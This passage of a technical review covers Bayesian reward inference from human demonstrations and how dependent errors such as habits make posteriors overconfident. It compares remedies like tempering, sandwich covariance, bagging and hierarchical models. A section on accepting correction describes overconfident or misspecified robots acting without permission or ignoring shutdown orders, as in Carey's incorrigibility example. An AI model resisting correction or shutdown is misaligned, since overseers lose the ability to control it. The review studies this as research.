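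Mistakes did make the robot stop too early. It wrongly declared that it had seen enough in fewer than 5 percent of cases until about 20 percent of the demonstrations were suboptimal, and the rate rose further beyond that point. Trinh and colleagues don't describe any link between one error and the next in this test, so it probably shows the effect of making more errors, not of repeating the same ones. They left fitting the rationality parameter to each demonstrator for future work.

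They also tried the rule with 11 people, whose demonstrations were suboptimal 14 percent of the time on a grid and 8 percent in a driving task. The robot stopped after seeing 22 percent of the states on the grid and 25 percent in the driving task, less than half of what the two other rules needed. Participants rated its policies slightly higher on average, but the difference was not statistically significant.

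It also needed over 60 percent fewer demonstrations than in the simulations. Trinh and colleagues suggest that people chose more informative demonstrations than the random ones in the simulations. An overconfident posterior could have had the same effect, and ratings out of five are too rough to rule that out.

Bajgar and colleagues came closest to directly testing how overconfidence affects questioning. Their robots could request up to 30 short demonstrations, choosing the starting states expected to reveal most about the reward. The robot using AVRIL, the approximate method with the overconfident intervals, stopped improving after about 10 requests. QVIRL did nearly as well as ValueWalk. Bajgar and colleagues attribute AVRIL's result to its uncertainty estimates, which they think updated too little to guide the requests.

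That explanation is plausible, but AVRIL's posterior was also centred in the wrong place, pulled towards the prior. When the robot planned for AVRIL's mean reward after a fixed set of demonstrations, it did worse than a random policy. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the damage came from the posterior's width alone.

### Accepting correction

A robot that is unsure what a person wants has a reason to let the person overrule it. In the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a robot is considering an action with an unknown value U to a person. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait. A rational person allows the action only if U is positive. The robot's gain from waiting is therefore:

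average of max(U, 0) − max(average of U, 0)

The gain from waiting is never negative, and it is zero if the robot is certain. Suppose the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with a mean of 1. If the standard deviation is 1, the gain is 0.083. If the mean is the same but the posterior is too narrow by a factor of 2.43, as for the 20 commuters observed on 50 mornings each, the gain drops to 0.001.

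When the person can also make mistakes, the gain from waiting for permission can become negative. If the person allows or forbids the action according to the Boltzmann model with alpha at 5, waiting is worth about 0.07 with the wider belief and −0.01 with the narrower one. The robot with the wider, well-calibrated belief therefore waits, while the overconfident robot acts without permission.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that an overconfident robot will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective. In their calculations, the robot was most useful when its belief had the same spread as the true posterior, so making it as uncertain as possible would not solve the problem.

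Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, obtained similar results for a robot that learns preferences from comparisons, such as which of two risottos a person prefers. They found that the robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about the person's preferences. But the robot gets its uncertainty from a likelihood that treats errors in different comparisons as independent. If the errors persist from one comparison to the next, the robot will have less of the uncertainty it needs to leave the switch alone.

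Overconfidence also affects how many corrections a robot needs. Suppose that, after taking route A ten times out of habit, the commuter thinks about his choice and tells the robot to take route B. If the robot treats the order as one more Boltzmann choice, the product likelihood still leaves odds of 8,100 to 1 for R1. He would have to give the order eleven times before R1 was no longer the more probable reward. If the robot had counted the ten habitual choices as one, two orders would be enough.

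*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies robots that learn from orders in this way. It proves that a robot with the right model does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, because it can sometimes recognize a mistaken order. It then examines what happens when the model is wrong.

A wrong rationality parameter, alpha, changes the decisions of a Bayesian robot but not those of a robot that uses the maximum-likelihood reward. The error only rescales the maximum-likelihood reward, but a Bayesian robot also has a prior, which the data can outweigh when alpha is too high. Counting every order ten times would also change only the Bayesian robot's decisions. But if the robot overcounts only some of the orders, as when ten orders for A come from one habit and three orders for B are independent, the maximum-likelihood reward changes too.

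In simulations with ten relevant features, robots whose models left some out obeyed less often than they should have, and could do worse than if they had simply followed every order. Robots whose models included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more often and still did better than blindly obedient ones. The simulations show that disobedience under a wrong model can do harm, but they don't measure the effect of a narrow posterior, because the robots used point estimates and the simulated people's errors were independent.

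Milli and colleagues also proposed a check for missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders and tests, for each one separately, whether some reward would make it the best action. If too many orders fail this test, the robot keeps obeying. In their simulations, the check helped robots with missing features and did not harm the others. It would not detect a habit, because each repetition of route A, taken separately, is the best action under some reward.

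Restoring the right amount of uncertainty doesn't help if the robot's list of possible rewards is wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives the example of a robot choosing between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the person knows which. In one case in ten, a programming error changes the minus sign to a plus. The risky action then looks better for either value of θ, so the robot takes it whatever the person says, even if told to shut down. If θ is 1, the robot loses 50. The error and θ = 1 occur together 5 percent of the time, which adds an average loss of 2.5, more than the robot could gain even if everything else went well.

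Carey points out that the proof about disobedience requires a correct posterior, which this robot doesn't have. A robot that multiplies likelihoods for dependent actions doesn't have one either. In his example, the average gain can be positive if the robot is programmed to obey every shutdown order. A person who orders the safe action, and then orders a shutdown if the robot starts on the risky one instead, gains 0.9 on average. But if the robot can avoid the state in which the off switch works, the average can again be negative.

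## Can the posterior be widened without a new model of the person?

The posterior can be widened without a new model of the person if it has the right centre and the data come from enough people. An observer can keep the product likelihood and reduce its weight, or measure how much the estimate actually varies and use that as the posterior's width. Both methods require knowing how strongly a person's errors are related, so the first step is to check for dependence.

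### Looking for dependence

Simulation is the most direct test, because the observer knows the true reward and can count how often the 90 percent interval contains it, as Bajgar and colleagues did. A hundred simulated demonstrators are enough to distinguish 90 percent coverage from 75 percent. Trinh and colleagues similarly tested their bounds on a robot's loss by comparing them with the true loss. To detect harm from dependence, the simulated people must make errors that persist throughout the recording, such as those caused by a habit or a false belief. The reliability of the result then depends on how accurately the researchers have guessed the way real people err.

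Researchers can't observe a real person's reward, but they can estimate how likely the person is to take each action in a state they visit often. Bajgar and colleagues also checked these action probabilities in their 2026 simulations. The 90 percent intervals contained the expert's true probability 91.0 percent of the time for ValueWalk, 91.3 percent for QVIRL and 72.7 percent for AVRIL, so AVRIL was overconfident on this check too.

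Persistent errors also affect the order of the choices. Suppose a commuter takes route A on 73 mornings out of 100. If the mornings are independent, every order of those choices is equally likely, and most orders have between 32 and 47 changes of route. A commuter who repeats yesterday's route with probability 0.8, and otherwise chooses afresh, changes route about eight times. Wrong choices also come in longer runs. About 9 percent of records with independent choices contain five or more wrong choices in a row, compared with over 90 percent for the repeating commuter.

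The order of a person's choices doesn't reveal a tendency that never changes. A commuter who takes route A with probability 0.591 every morning produces a sequence with no unusual pattern. To detect such tendencies, the observer has to compare people. For 20 commuters with 50 mornings each, the product likelihood predicts that the number of A's will vary between commuters with a standard deviation of 3.1. If choices by the same commuter have a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation is actually 7.6.

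People can also be compared through prediction. Suppose an observer fits the reward to a very long record of one commuter from this population, then predicts new choices. The average log loss is about 0.53 for the same commuter's later mornings and 0.64 for another commuter's. If everyone had the same tendency, both losses would be 0.58. For two-way choices like these, the gap between the two losses roughly equals the correlation when the correlation is small.

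Holding out randomly chosen state-action pairs would miss this gap, because the rest of the same person's record stays in the training data. In the Atari game Pong, QVIRL gave held-out demonstrations a much higher probability than three rival methods did. But the demonstrations came from a trained program, so the test couldn't show how well a reward learned from one person predicts another person's behavior.

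### Tempering the likelihood

A tempered posterior raises the likelihood to a power η below one before combining it with the prior:

P(R | demonstrations) ∝ P(demonstrations | R)^η × P(R)

Raising the likelihood to the power η multiplies every action's term in the log-likelihood by η, and so multiplies the curvature H by η. For a single reward parameter, the posterior variance becomes 1/(ηH). The estimate's real variance is the design effect divided by H, so setting η to 1 divided by the design effect gives the posterior the right width.

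The 20 commuters have a design effect of 5.9, so the power η should be 0.17. The 95 percent interval then extends 0.34 on either side of the estimate instead of 0.14. For a commuter who chose route A once and repeated it for ten mornings, the design effect is 10 and η is 0.1. The odds fall from e¹⁰ to e, or about 2.7 to 1, which is correct because the commuter made only one choice.

Tempering corrects the posterior's width on average, but not for each record. For the commuter who repeats yesterday's route with probability 0.8, the design effect over ten mornings is 5.4. Ten A's give tempered odds of 6.3 to 1, close to the correct 6.9 to 1. Seven A's and three B's give tempered odds of 2.1 to 1 in any order, but the correct odds can be 1.5 to 1 or 3.7 to 1 depending on when the B's occur. Raising the product likelihood to a power can't recover this information, because the product likelihood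 doesn't depend on the order.

When there are several parameters, a single power may not correct all of their intervals. For example, if the driver who tends to turn left always finds the toll road on the left, while the scenic road is equally often on either side, the design effect is 5.9 for the toll weight and 0.9 for the scenery weight. A power of 0.17 corrects the toll interval but makes the scenery interval about two and a half times as wide as it should be. A power of 0.24 gives the two intervals an average coverage of 95 percent, but the toll interval contains the true weight only 90 percent of the time, while the scenery interval nearly always does.

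### Tempering and the rationality parameter

It is tempting to think that tempering simply means assuming a less reliable demonstrator. Whether it does depends on how the observer writes the likelihood. Ramachandran and Amir treated the denominator as a constant, so their posterior is proportional to:

exp(α Σ Q*(sᵢ, aᵢ; R)) × P(R)

Raising the exponential to the power η only replaces α with ηα, so in this version tempering is the same as lowering α.

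They differ once the likelihood includes the sum over actions, as it does in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the paper that introduced AVRIL. For one action a, the log-likelihood becomes:

Tempered: ηα Q*(a) − η log Σ exp(α Q*(a′))

With alpha lowered: ηα Q*(a) − log Σ exp(ηα Q*(a′))

Only the second terms differ. For the 20 commuters, who take route A 73.1 percent of the time, tempering with η at 0.17 leaves the estimate of θ at 1 and raises its standard deviation from 0.071 to 0.17. Lowering alpha from 1 to 0.17 moves the estimate to 5.9, because people who choose this erratically would take A so often only if it were much better. The standard deviation rises to 0.42, so the estimate is still 14 standard deviations above zero, as it was before, and the observer is no less certain that A is the better route. A prior that rules out large rewards would change this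 result, but for reasons unrelated to dependence.

The two operations agree when the observer compares only R1 and R2. Those rewards are mirror images, so the sums over actions are equal and cancel. Someone who saw only this example could wrongly conclude that the operations are always interchangeable.

### Replacing the covariance

The sandwich adjustment corrects every parameter at once. The observer finds the best-fitting reward and the curvature H at that reward. The observer then adds up the scores of each person's actions and takes the outer product of each person's total with itself. The sum of these products over people estimates J, and H⁻¹JH⁻¹ replaces the posterior covariance.

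Each commuter's scores have to be added before they are squared. A commuter who takes route A on 30 mornings out of 50 has a total score of 30 × 0.269 − 20 × 0.731, or −6.6, and its square is 43. Squaring the 50 scores first and then adding them gives only 12.9, because this leaves out the products of scores from different mornings. Over all 20 commuters, the separate squares add up to approximately H, so the posterior is overconfident again.

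An observer who needs sample rewards, perhaps to plan cautiously, can stretch the existing samples away from their centre until they have the new covariance. This makes sense if the posterior has a single, roughly normal peak. Ramachandran and Amir describe reward posteriors as typically having several peaks, and stretching samples from such a posterior would move them towards rewards that explain the behaviour badly. The formula also fails when H has no inverse.

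### Resampling people instead of actions

Bagging computes a posterior for each of many resampled data sets and averages these posteriors. To build each data set, the observer draws a commuter at random from the 20, with replacement, 20 times, so some commuters can appear more than once and others not at all. Each commuter's 50 mornings stay together. The centre of the posterior varies from one resample to the next, and this variation adds to the width of the averaged posterior.

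Fan and colleagues give the resulting covariance, which Huggins and Miller derived for large samples:

(H⁻¹ + H⁻¹JH⁻¹)/c

Here c is the size of each resample divided by the size of the original data. When c is 1, bagging by commuter gives a variance of (1 + 5.9)/H, which is slightly too large. If the observer resamples single mornings instead, every resample mixes everybody's choices, and no one's habit is missing or doubled. The centre then moves only as much as it would with independent choices, and the variance is 2/H.

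| Method, for 20 commuters with 50 mornings each | Variance, as a multiple of 1/H | How often the 95% interval contains the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Product likelihood | 1 | 58% |
| Tempering with η at 0.17 | 5.9 | 95% |
| Sandwich, adding up scores by commuter | 5.9 | 95% |
| Bagging by commuter | 6.9 | 97% |
| Bagging by single morning | 2 | 75% |
| Bagging by single morning, with c at 2 | 1 | 58% |

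These figures assume that the observer knows the design effect or estimates it exactly. The last row shows the result of following a standard rule for choosing c, which removes the extra width by comparing the bagged variance with the ordinary one. For commuters, the rule gives c = 6.9/5.9, or resamples of about 23 people, and the correct variance of 5.9/H. For single mornings, it gives c = 2, which exactly restores the posterior the observer was trying to correct.

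Resampling whole demonstrations instead of whole people is enough only if errors do not persist from one demonstration to the next.

Bagging takes a lot of computation, because Huggins and Miller recommend 50 to 100 resamples and each needs its own posterior. In November 2025, Fan and colleagues reduced the computation by using a fast variational approximation for each resample. They proved that, with c at 1 and a large sample, the resulting regions contain the best-fitting parameter with at least the stated probability. The proof requires independent observations, and the 75 percent in the table shows how the guarantee can fail when observations are dependent.

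They also tested the method on neural networks for regression whose assumed noise had too-thin tails. Across six settings, nominal 95 percent prediction intervals contained 92.9 to 93.8 percent of the observations without bagging and 94.6 to 95.7 percent with it. The improvement was consistent, but the original error was far smaller than in the commuting example.

### Letting the data choose the power

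Observers seldom know the design effect, so statisticians have proposed ways to choose η from the data. Wu and Martin compared four of them in 2020. Grünwald's SafeBayes picks the η that best predicts each observation from the earlier ones. Holmes and Walker match the information gained from the data to the amount expected if the model were true. Lyddon and colleagues match the posterior's overall spread to the sandwich covariance.

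Syring and Martin choose the power by targeting coverage directly. Their algorithm treats the original estimate as the truth and draws bootstrap resamples of the data. For each candidate power, it computes a posterior from every resample and checks whether the 95 percent region contains the original estimate. It adjusts the power until this is true for 95 percent of the resamples.

The table shows Wu and Martin's results for the most severe versions of two problems. In the linear regression, the size of the noise depended on one of the predictors. In the medical example, they used a logistic curve of the wrong shape to estimate how much patients had to improve before most of them felt that a treatment had worked.

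| Method | Uneven noise, 100 observations | Uneven noise, 400 observations | Wrong curve, 100 observations | Wrong curve, 400 observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syring and Martin | 98% | 95% | 74% | 24% |
| SafeBayes | 87% | 84% | 75% | 29% |
| Holmes and Walker | 80% | 81% | 73% | 23% |
| Lyddon and colleagues | 38% | 69% | 73% | 24% |

With uneven noise, the estimates were close to the truth on average and only the posterior's width was wrong. Syring and Martin's algorithm corrected the width with a power of about 0.5. The method of Lyddon and colleagues chose an average power of 2.45 at the smaller sample size, which narrowed a posterior that was already too narrow. With the wrong curve, the posterior's centre was wrong, and all four methods did worse as the amount of data grew.

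Wu and Martin fixed the medical example by replacing the likelihood with a loss function that is smallest at the true threshold whatever the shape of the curve. Syring and Martin's algorithm then achieved 93 to 97 percent coverage. Doing the same for rewards would require a loss function that is smallest at the true reward whatever the person's biases. Such a function is much harder to find because the same behaviour can come from different combinations of reward and bias.

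All the observations in these simulations were independent, even in the regression with uneven noise, which Wu and Martin call "dependent errors". Dependence would probably change the ranking. Syring and Martin's algorithm should find the right power for the commuters if it resamples people, but it would settle on a power near 1 if it resampled single mornings. SafeBayes could also fail, because it chooses the power that best predicts the next observation. If a commuter never changes route, yesterday's choice predicts today's perfectly, so the best predictions come from giving the record as much weight as possible. SafeBayes would therefore tend to discount the record less when habits are stronger.

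*Generalized Bayes for Causal Inference* (2026) suggests that the choice between a formula and a bootstrap matters less. On nine synthetic data sets, calculating the power from an estimated variance gave about the same coverage as using 100 bootstrap resamples, with less computation. For demonstrations, either method would have to treat each person as the unit.

### Powers that vanish or become infinite

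Cross-validation, which tests predictions on data left out of the fit, is another common way to tune a model. Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026) used it in *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering* to choose the power for a linear regression at sample sizes from 100 to 5,000. They generated 1,000 independent data sets in most settings. In one version, the fitted model left out a predictor that mattered.

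With that flawed model, the Bayesian form of cross-validation gave powers that shrank roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of observations, so the posterior hardly narrows as data accumulate. With the correct model, the same method gave an effectively infinite power about half the time, which puts all the probability on a single estimate. A training/test split gave a similar mix of powers whether the model was right or wrong. With SafeBayes, the power settled near a constant.

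Ray and colleagues proved that, when the power shrinks as n grows, the posterior stays approximately normal around the maximum-likelihood estimate only if the power shrinks more slowly than 1/n. The power must shrink more slowly than 1/√n for the posterior mean to stay close enough to that estimate to share its usual sampling distribution.

These limits matter for a long record of one person's choices. If every pair of choices has a correlation of 0.1, the record never provides more information than ten independent choices would, so the right power is about 10/n. The normal approximation fails when the power shrinks at exactly this rate. The prior continues to shape the posterior however long the observer watches, and large-sample formulas do not reliably give the posterior's width.

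### Faster calibration

Syring and Martin's algorithm needs a new posterior for every resample and every candidate power. When the posterior is over rewards, computing each one may require solving many planning problems. *Fast Calibration of Generalized Posteriors via Dirichlet Reweighting* (Sugasawa, 2026) avoids most of this work. It gives each observation a random weight instead of resampling the data, then reuses one set of posterior samples, weighting each sample by how well it fits the reweighted data. It draws a new set only when most of the weight falls on too few of the old samples.

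In a regression with 100 observations and 200 sets of weights, calibration took 1.1 seconds, compared with 53.5 seconds for the original algorithm. Coverage over 100 simulated data sets was 96.7 and 95.7 percent, respectively. In a classification problem with 462 patients and 500 sets of weights, calibration took 12 seconds, compared with about three hours for the original algorithm, and both methods chose a power of 0.25.

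Sugasawa also let each group of observations have its own power, which would suit demonstrators who differ in how badly the model fits them. The test used 20 groups of 15 observations with varying numbers of outliers. Separate powers gave 93.1 percent coverage, because 15 observations are too few to choose a power reliably. Pulling the separate powers towards a shared one raised coverage to 95.9 percent. A single shared power gave 98.0 percent, but with wider intervals.

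This version still wouldn't correct for a person's repeated errors, because it draws a separate weight for every observation and keeps each group's total weight fixed. Sugasawa notes that the weights do not reproduce dependence within a group. One possible remedy is to draw a single weight per person and apply it to all of that person's actions. Old samples could be reused in the same way, although heavier weights on whole people would probably make them unusable sooner. Sugasawa justifies the method with an informal large-sample argument but does not prove that the chosen power achieves the stated coverage.

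These newer methods have been tested on regression, classification, image models and treatment effects, but not on rewards inferred from behaviour. In reward inference, the closest thing to tempering is still Brown and Niekum's removal of duplicate state-action pairs.

### Too few demonstrators

Any correction that measures dependence by comparing people is unreliable when there are few of them. Suppose the true design effect is 5.9. With 20 commuters, the estimate falls between 2.8 and 10.2 in 95 percent of samples. With five, it falls between 0.7 and 16, so the observer may conclude there is no dependence. A nominal 95 percent interval based on the estimate contains the truth about 94 percent of the time with 20 people, 88 percent with five and 70 percent with two.

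Student's t distribution allows for this by widening the interval further. With five people, the interval extends 2.78 estimated standard deviations on either side instead of 1.96, and with two it extends 12.7. Bagging has a similar difficulty, since five people yield only 126 different resamples. With a single demonstrator, the observer has to take a correlation from earlier studies of similar people or guess one.

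### A posterior in the wrong place

Widening also can't move a posterior that is centred on the wrong reward. The commuter who overestimates route A's delays, and so takes route B 70 percent of the time, makes independent choices, so the design effect is 1 and bootstrap calibration would barely change the interval.

After 1,000 mornings, an observer who already knew the true reward could widen the interval enough to include it by setting the power to about 1/190, so that the mornings counted as roughly five. After 10,000 mornings, the power would have to be about 1/1,900, which again leaves the equivalent of about five mornings, and the centre of the posterior would still favour route B.

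## Can the dependence itself be modelled?

An observer can model the dependence by adding a hidden variable that several actions share, such as a habit or a mistaken belief, and averaging over its possible values. This can also move the posterior's centre towards the true reward, which widening alone can't do. But the result relies on the prior for the hidden variable, because the observer often can't tell from behaviour alone whether a person has a bias or an unusual preference.

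### Multiply first, then average

Let zᵢ stand for everything about person i that affects their choices and stays the same throughout the data, apart from the reward. Let φ describe the population, for example how common a certain habit is. If aᵢⱼₜ is the action that person i took at step t of demonstration j, the likelihood of a shared reward R is proportional to:

∫ p(φ) Πᵢ [ ∫ p(zᵢ | R, φ) Πⱼ Πₜ P(aᵢⱼₜ | sᵢⱼₜ, R, zᵢ) dzᵢ ] dφ

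The symbol Π means a product over the index below it. The inner integral averages the product of one person's action probabilities over the possible values of zᵢ. The outer integral does the same for the population, which allows for a cause everyone shares, such as a rumour. The 2007 likelihood has neither integral.

A beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, can describe how the probability of taking route A varies among the commuters whose choices have a correlation of 0.1. Its mean is 0.731 under R1 and 0.269 under R2. If ten different commuters each take A once, the odds for R1 are 22,000 to 1, as before. If one commuter takes A ten times, integrating over that commuter's probability of taking A gives odds of about 220 to 1. For 20 commuters with 50 mornings each, the model gives θ a standard deviation of about 0.17. Tempering gave the same figure but required the observer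 to choose a power, which this model does not.

### A joint prior over rewards and policies

The most general choice for z is the person's whole policy. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis's 2011 model makes this choice. It has a prior over rewards and, for each reward, a prior over the policies that someone with that reward might follow. The Boltzmann policy distribution is a later model with the same structure.

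To compute the posterior, they used Metropolis–Hastings sampling. In each round, the sampler proposes a reward and a value of alpha from the prior, works out the Boltzmann policy for that pair, and calculates how probable this policy makes the recorded actions. If the new pair makes the record more probable than the current pair does, the sampler moves to it. Otherwise it moves with a probability equal to the ratio of the two. (The printed pseudocode also divides by the prior density, which would cancel the prior's influence. The derivation next to it does not call for this step.)

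The second sampler also reconstructs the rewards that the person might have received along the way. It alternates between drawing a sequence of these rewards and drawing a reward function that fits the sequence. The reconstructed rewards provide extra information, but the method requires a strong assumption about how the rewards arise.

Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis tested both samplers on random decision problems and random mazes, with 100 runs for each setting. They found that 10,000 samples were enough after 2,000 warm-up rounds. Policies based on the first sampler's rewards consistently did better than the demonstrator, even when the demonstrator was nearly optimal. Policies based on the second sampler's rewards did so less reliably.

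These experiments used only a small part of what the model allows. Every demonstrator followed a Boltzmann policy, so alpha was the only hidden variable, and no demonstrator habitually chose the worse action. The experiments measured how much value the resulting policies lost, which is little guide to the posterior's width.

### Several demonstrators

In their second 2011 paper, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf gave each demonstration its own reward and alpha. Both come from distributions that are also unknown, so each demonstration helps the observer interpret the others.

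The experiment tested the hierarchical model on simulated demonstrators with different rewards, each of whom supplied one 50-step demonstration. With 20 demonstrators, policies from the hierarchical model lost less value than those from a model with one shared reward. The advantage grew as the number of demonstrators increased, while the shared-reward model slowly got worse. These results support modelling differences in what people want, but the experiment did not include demonstrators who want the same thing and have different habits.

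To model habits, an observer can keep the reward the same for everyone and let only the policies differ. The observer must also group the data by person. The 2011 model treats each demonstration as a separate case, so it would treat ten demonstrations by one commuter as if they came from ten commuters.

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf also proposed a model without the Boltzmann formula. The observer first infers the policy from the actions, then finds the rewards under which that policy would be nearly optimal. A prior describes how much value the person might be losing compared with an optimal policy. For each possible limit on this loss, the model gives equal weight to all the rewards under which the policy loses less than the limit.

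In the two-route example, always taking A loses nothing per morning under R1 and 1 under R2. Suppose the limit has an exponential prior with a mean of 1. With probability 0.632 the limit is below 1, and only R1 qualifies. Otherwise both rewards qualify and are equally probable. Once the observer knows the policy, R1 therefore has a probability of 0.816, or odds of 4.4 to 1. As with the Boltzmann policy distribution, observing more mornings cannot raise these odds, but changing the prior on the limit can. With a mean of 0.1, the same policy gives odds of about 44,000 to 1.

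### Inferring how reliable a person is

Many methods add only one hidden variable, the rationality parameter alpha, and so treat a habit as a sign of reliability. With the exponential prior that Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis used, the mean estimate of alpha rises from 1 to 2.7 after a commuter takes route A ten times. The higher estimate implies that the commuter chooses carefully, although he may have chosen once and then repeated the trip out of habit.

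Fixing alpha at a low value does not solve the problem either. A lower alpha brings the action probabilities in a state closer together, so each choice moves the log odds less. But the likelihood still has one factor per action, so the hundredth A moves the log odds as much as the first. With alpha at 0.1, ten A's give odds of 2.7 to 1, which happens to be right for a commuter who never changes route, but a hundred A's give 22,000 to 1 again. With alpha this low, the model also predicts that the commuter will take route B on almost half of all mornings, which the record contradicts.

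### When no available reward fits

Inferring the rationality parameter alpha can also warn the robot that its list of rewards is incomplete. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) let a robot infer alpha and the reward together. If a person's behaviour looks random even under the best available reward, the robot can stop and ask what the person wants. Doubling a reward and halving alpha leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged, so they fixed the overall size of the reward weights to make the values of alpha comparable.

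Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot could consider three features: the efficiency of the motion, the distance from the table and the distance from a laptop. When the task was to keep the cup away from the laptop, ten of the 12 demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the right reward. When people instead had to keep the cup away from their own body, the robot had low confidence in every reward, because distance from the body was not one of its features.

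The signal failed in two other tests. In one, people again kept the cup away from their body but started from a different position. Some of their paths also avoided the laptop, and the robot became confident that they cared about the laptop. In the other, people tried to keep the cup close to the table. The robot's feature added up the cup's distance from the table along the whole path, so the ideal motion was to drop straight to the table and slide along it. Most people lowered the cup gradually instead, so a single demonstration left the robot unsure about a reward that was on its list, although it could identify that reward from all 12 demonstrations together.

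The laptop failure matters most for dependent errors. A false belief can make a person avoid something irrelevant to their aims, and if some available reward explains the avoidance well, the inferred alpha will be high. More demonstrations by the same person would strengthen the error. The second failure is milder, because a low alpha at least makes the robot cautious.

The signal improved what the robot learned from corrections. Bobu and colleagues asked another 12 people to push the arm while it was moving. The robot judged each push by how efficiently the push changed the features it knew about, and largely ignored pushes that those features could not account for. When people were correcting a feature the robot didn't know, it learned better behaviour than a robot with a fixed alpha. The two robots did about equally well when the feature was known.

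### Reliability that varies

People are often reliable in some situations and not in others. In *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, Osher Lerner replaces the single alpha with a function of the state, and gives each person their own version of it. A driver might choose well on motorways and badly at roundabouts, in every demonstration. The probability of a trajectory is:

P(trajectory) ∝ exp(−Σ α(s) × cost(s)), summing over the states visited

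Both α(s) and cost(s) are weighted sums of the same features of the state. Swapping the two sets of weights leaves every probability unchanged, so one driver's record is not enough to tell which set describes what the driver wants. Lerner therefore needs several people who share a reward but differ in where they are reliable.

Each person's weights apply to all of their demonstrations, so averaging over the weights would make those demonstrations dependent given the reward. But Lerner proposes to find only the most probable set of weights. A reward posterior that treats these weights as known would leave out the uncertainty about them and could still be too narrow. The only evidence so far is a preliminary test on a grid, in which the method recovered the weights of a simulated agent that followed the model exactly.

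*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) lets reliability vary between features of the task instead of between states. People first demonstrate the task without guidance and may neglect some features throughout. The researchers then ask them for more demonstrations in which they attend to the neglected features. The method assumes the same reward in both rounds but gives each feature its own rationality parameter in each round. In the second round, this parameter is high for the features people were told to attend to and low for the others.

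This is a sensible way to use what the observer knows about attention, and the second round supplies new evidence about the features neglected in the first. However, a low value only reduces the weight of each demonstration. If a person keeps misjudging a feature after being told to attend to it, the repeated mistakes still accumulate as evidence.

### Bias or preference?

The more kinds of error an observer allows, the more explanations fit the same behaviour. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person as a reward plus a planner. The planner is a rule that turns any reward into a policy, and it contains all of the person's biases. They prove that for every policy and every reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy.

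A commuter who always takes route A may prefer A and plan well, prefer B and always choose the worse option, or follow a fixed routine that has nothing to do with his preferences. All three explanations predict the same behaviour on every future morning. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows the policy perfectly, so more data cannot distinguish the three explanations.

In the hidden-variable model, the planner is z, and the likelihood of a reward is an average over planners. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this average is undefined until the observer chooses a prior over planners. The prior therefore limits how certain the posterior can become, just as a 10 percent chance of a mimicking bias limited the odds to 9 to 1.

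Preferring simple explanations isn't enough to rule out strange planners. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Putting a minus sign in front of both adds almost nothing to the program, so we can't use this measure to tell a person's reward from its exact opposite. They also argue that a realistic account of human biases would be longer than some absurd ones, because it would have to specify details such as how much an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate and for wine. This second claim is a conjecture that depends on what people consider realistic, whereas the result about opposite rewards follows from simple algebra.

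The result doesn't make reward inference hopeless, since people routinely judge what others want and where they go wrong, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions beyond simplicity, and that a robot needs some of them too. Assuming that people usually choose better options over worse ones is enough to rule out the commuter who always does the opposite of what he wants, but not to determine how much of a smoker's behaviour is preference and how much is weakness of will.

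### Learning biases from data

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested two such assumptions. They trained a neural network to act as the planner, so that it could learn whatever biases the demonstrator had. One algorithm first learned the planner from tasks with known rewards, then used it to infer the rewards in new tasks. The other, which had no known rewards, started from a planner trained to imitate an optimal agent, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together. Both algorithms assume that the demonstrator plans the same way across similar tasks.

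The demonstrators were simulated agents on 14-by-14 grids. For each type of agent, the algorithms received 8,000 policies, and the first algorithm also received the true rewards for 7,000 of them. Shah and colleagues then planned with the inferred rewards and measured the return as a percentage of the best possible. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network on optimal or Boltzmann agents instead of the actual demonstrator.

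| Demonstrator | Assumed optimal | Assumed Boltzmann | Planner learned from known rewards | Planner and rewards learned together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87% | 74% | 87% | 89% |
| Random errors only | 9% | 91% | 91% | 91% |
| Naive hyperbolic discounting | 86% | 74% | 91% | 88% |
| Naive hyperbolic discounting with random errors | 53% | 77% | 99% | 76% |
| Average of all 12 types | 67% | 80% | 90% | 86% |

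Learning the planner worked better on average than assuming the wrong one, but the network planned imprecisely. An exact planning calculation achieved 98 percent for an optimal demonstrator and at least 96 percent for four types of biased agent without random errors. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss of precision outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. But their exact planner achieved just 9 percent when the demonstrator made only random errors, so its advantage was limited to demonstrators who fitted its assumptions fairly well.

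Without the near-optimal starting point, the second algorithm inferred nearly worthless rewards, with an average return of 3 percent. Yet for an optimal demonstrator, this version predicted actions on new grids with 72 percent accuracy, compared with 64 percent for the original, so an observer who checked only the predictions would have chosen the version with the worse rewards. It had found a combination of planner and reward that explained the behaviour well but was wrong about what the agent wanted, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument.

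Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, train a network to predict the reward directly from behaviour, without a planner, using examples whose rewards are known. They prove that with enough data the predictions become as good as any Bayesian method could make them, provided that people behave the same way in training and in use. The method came close to the maximum score on the benchmark from Shah and colleagues.

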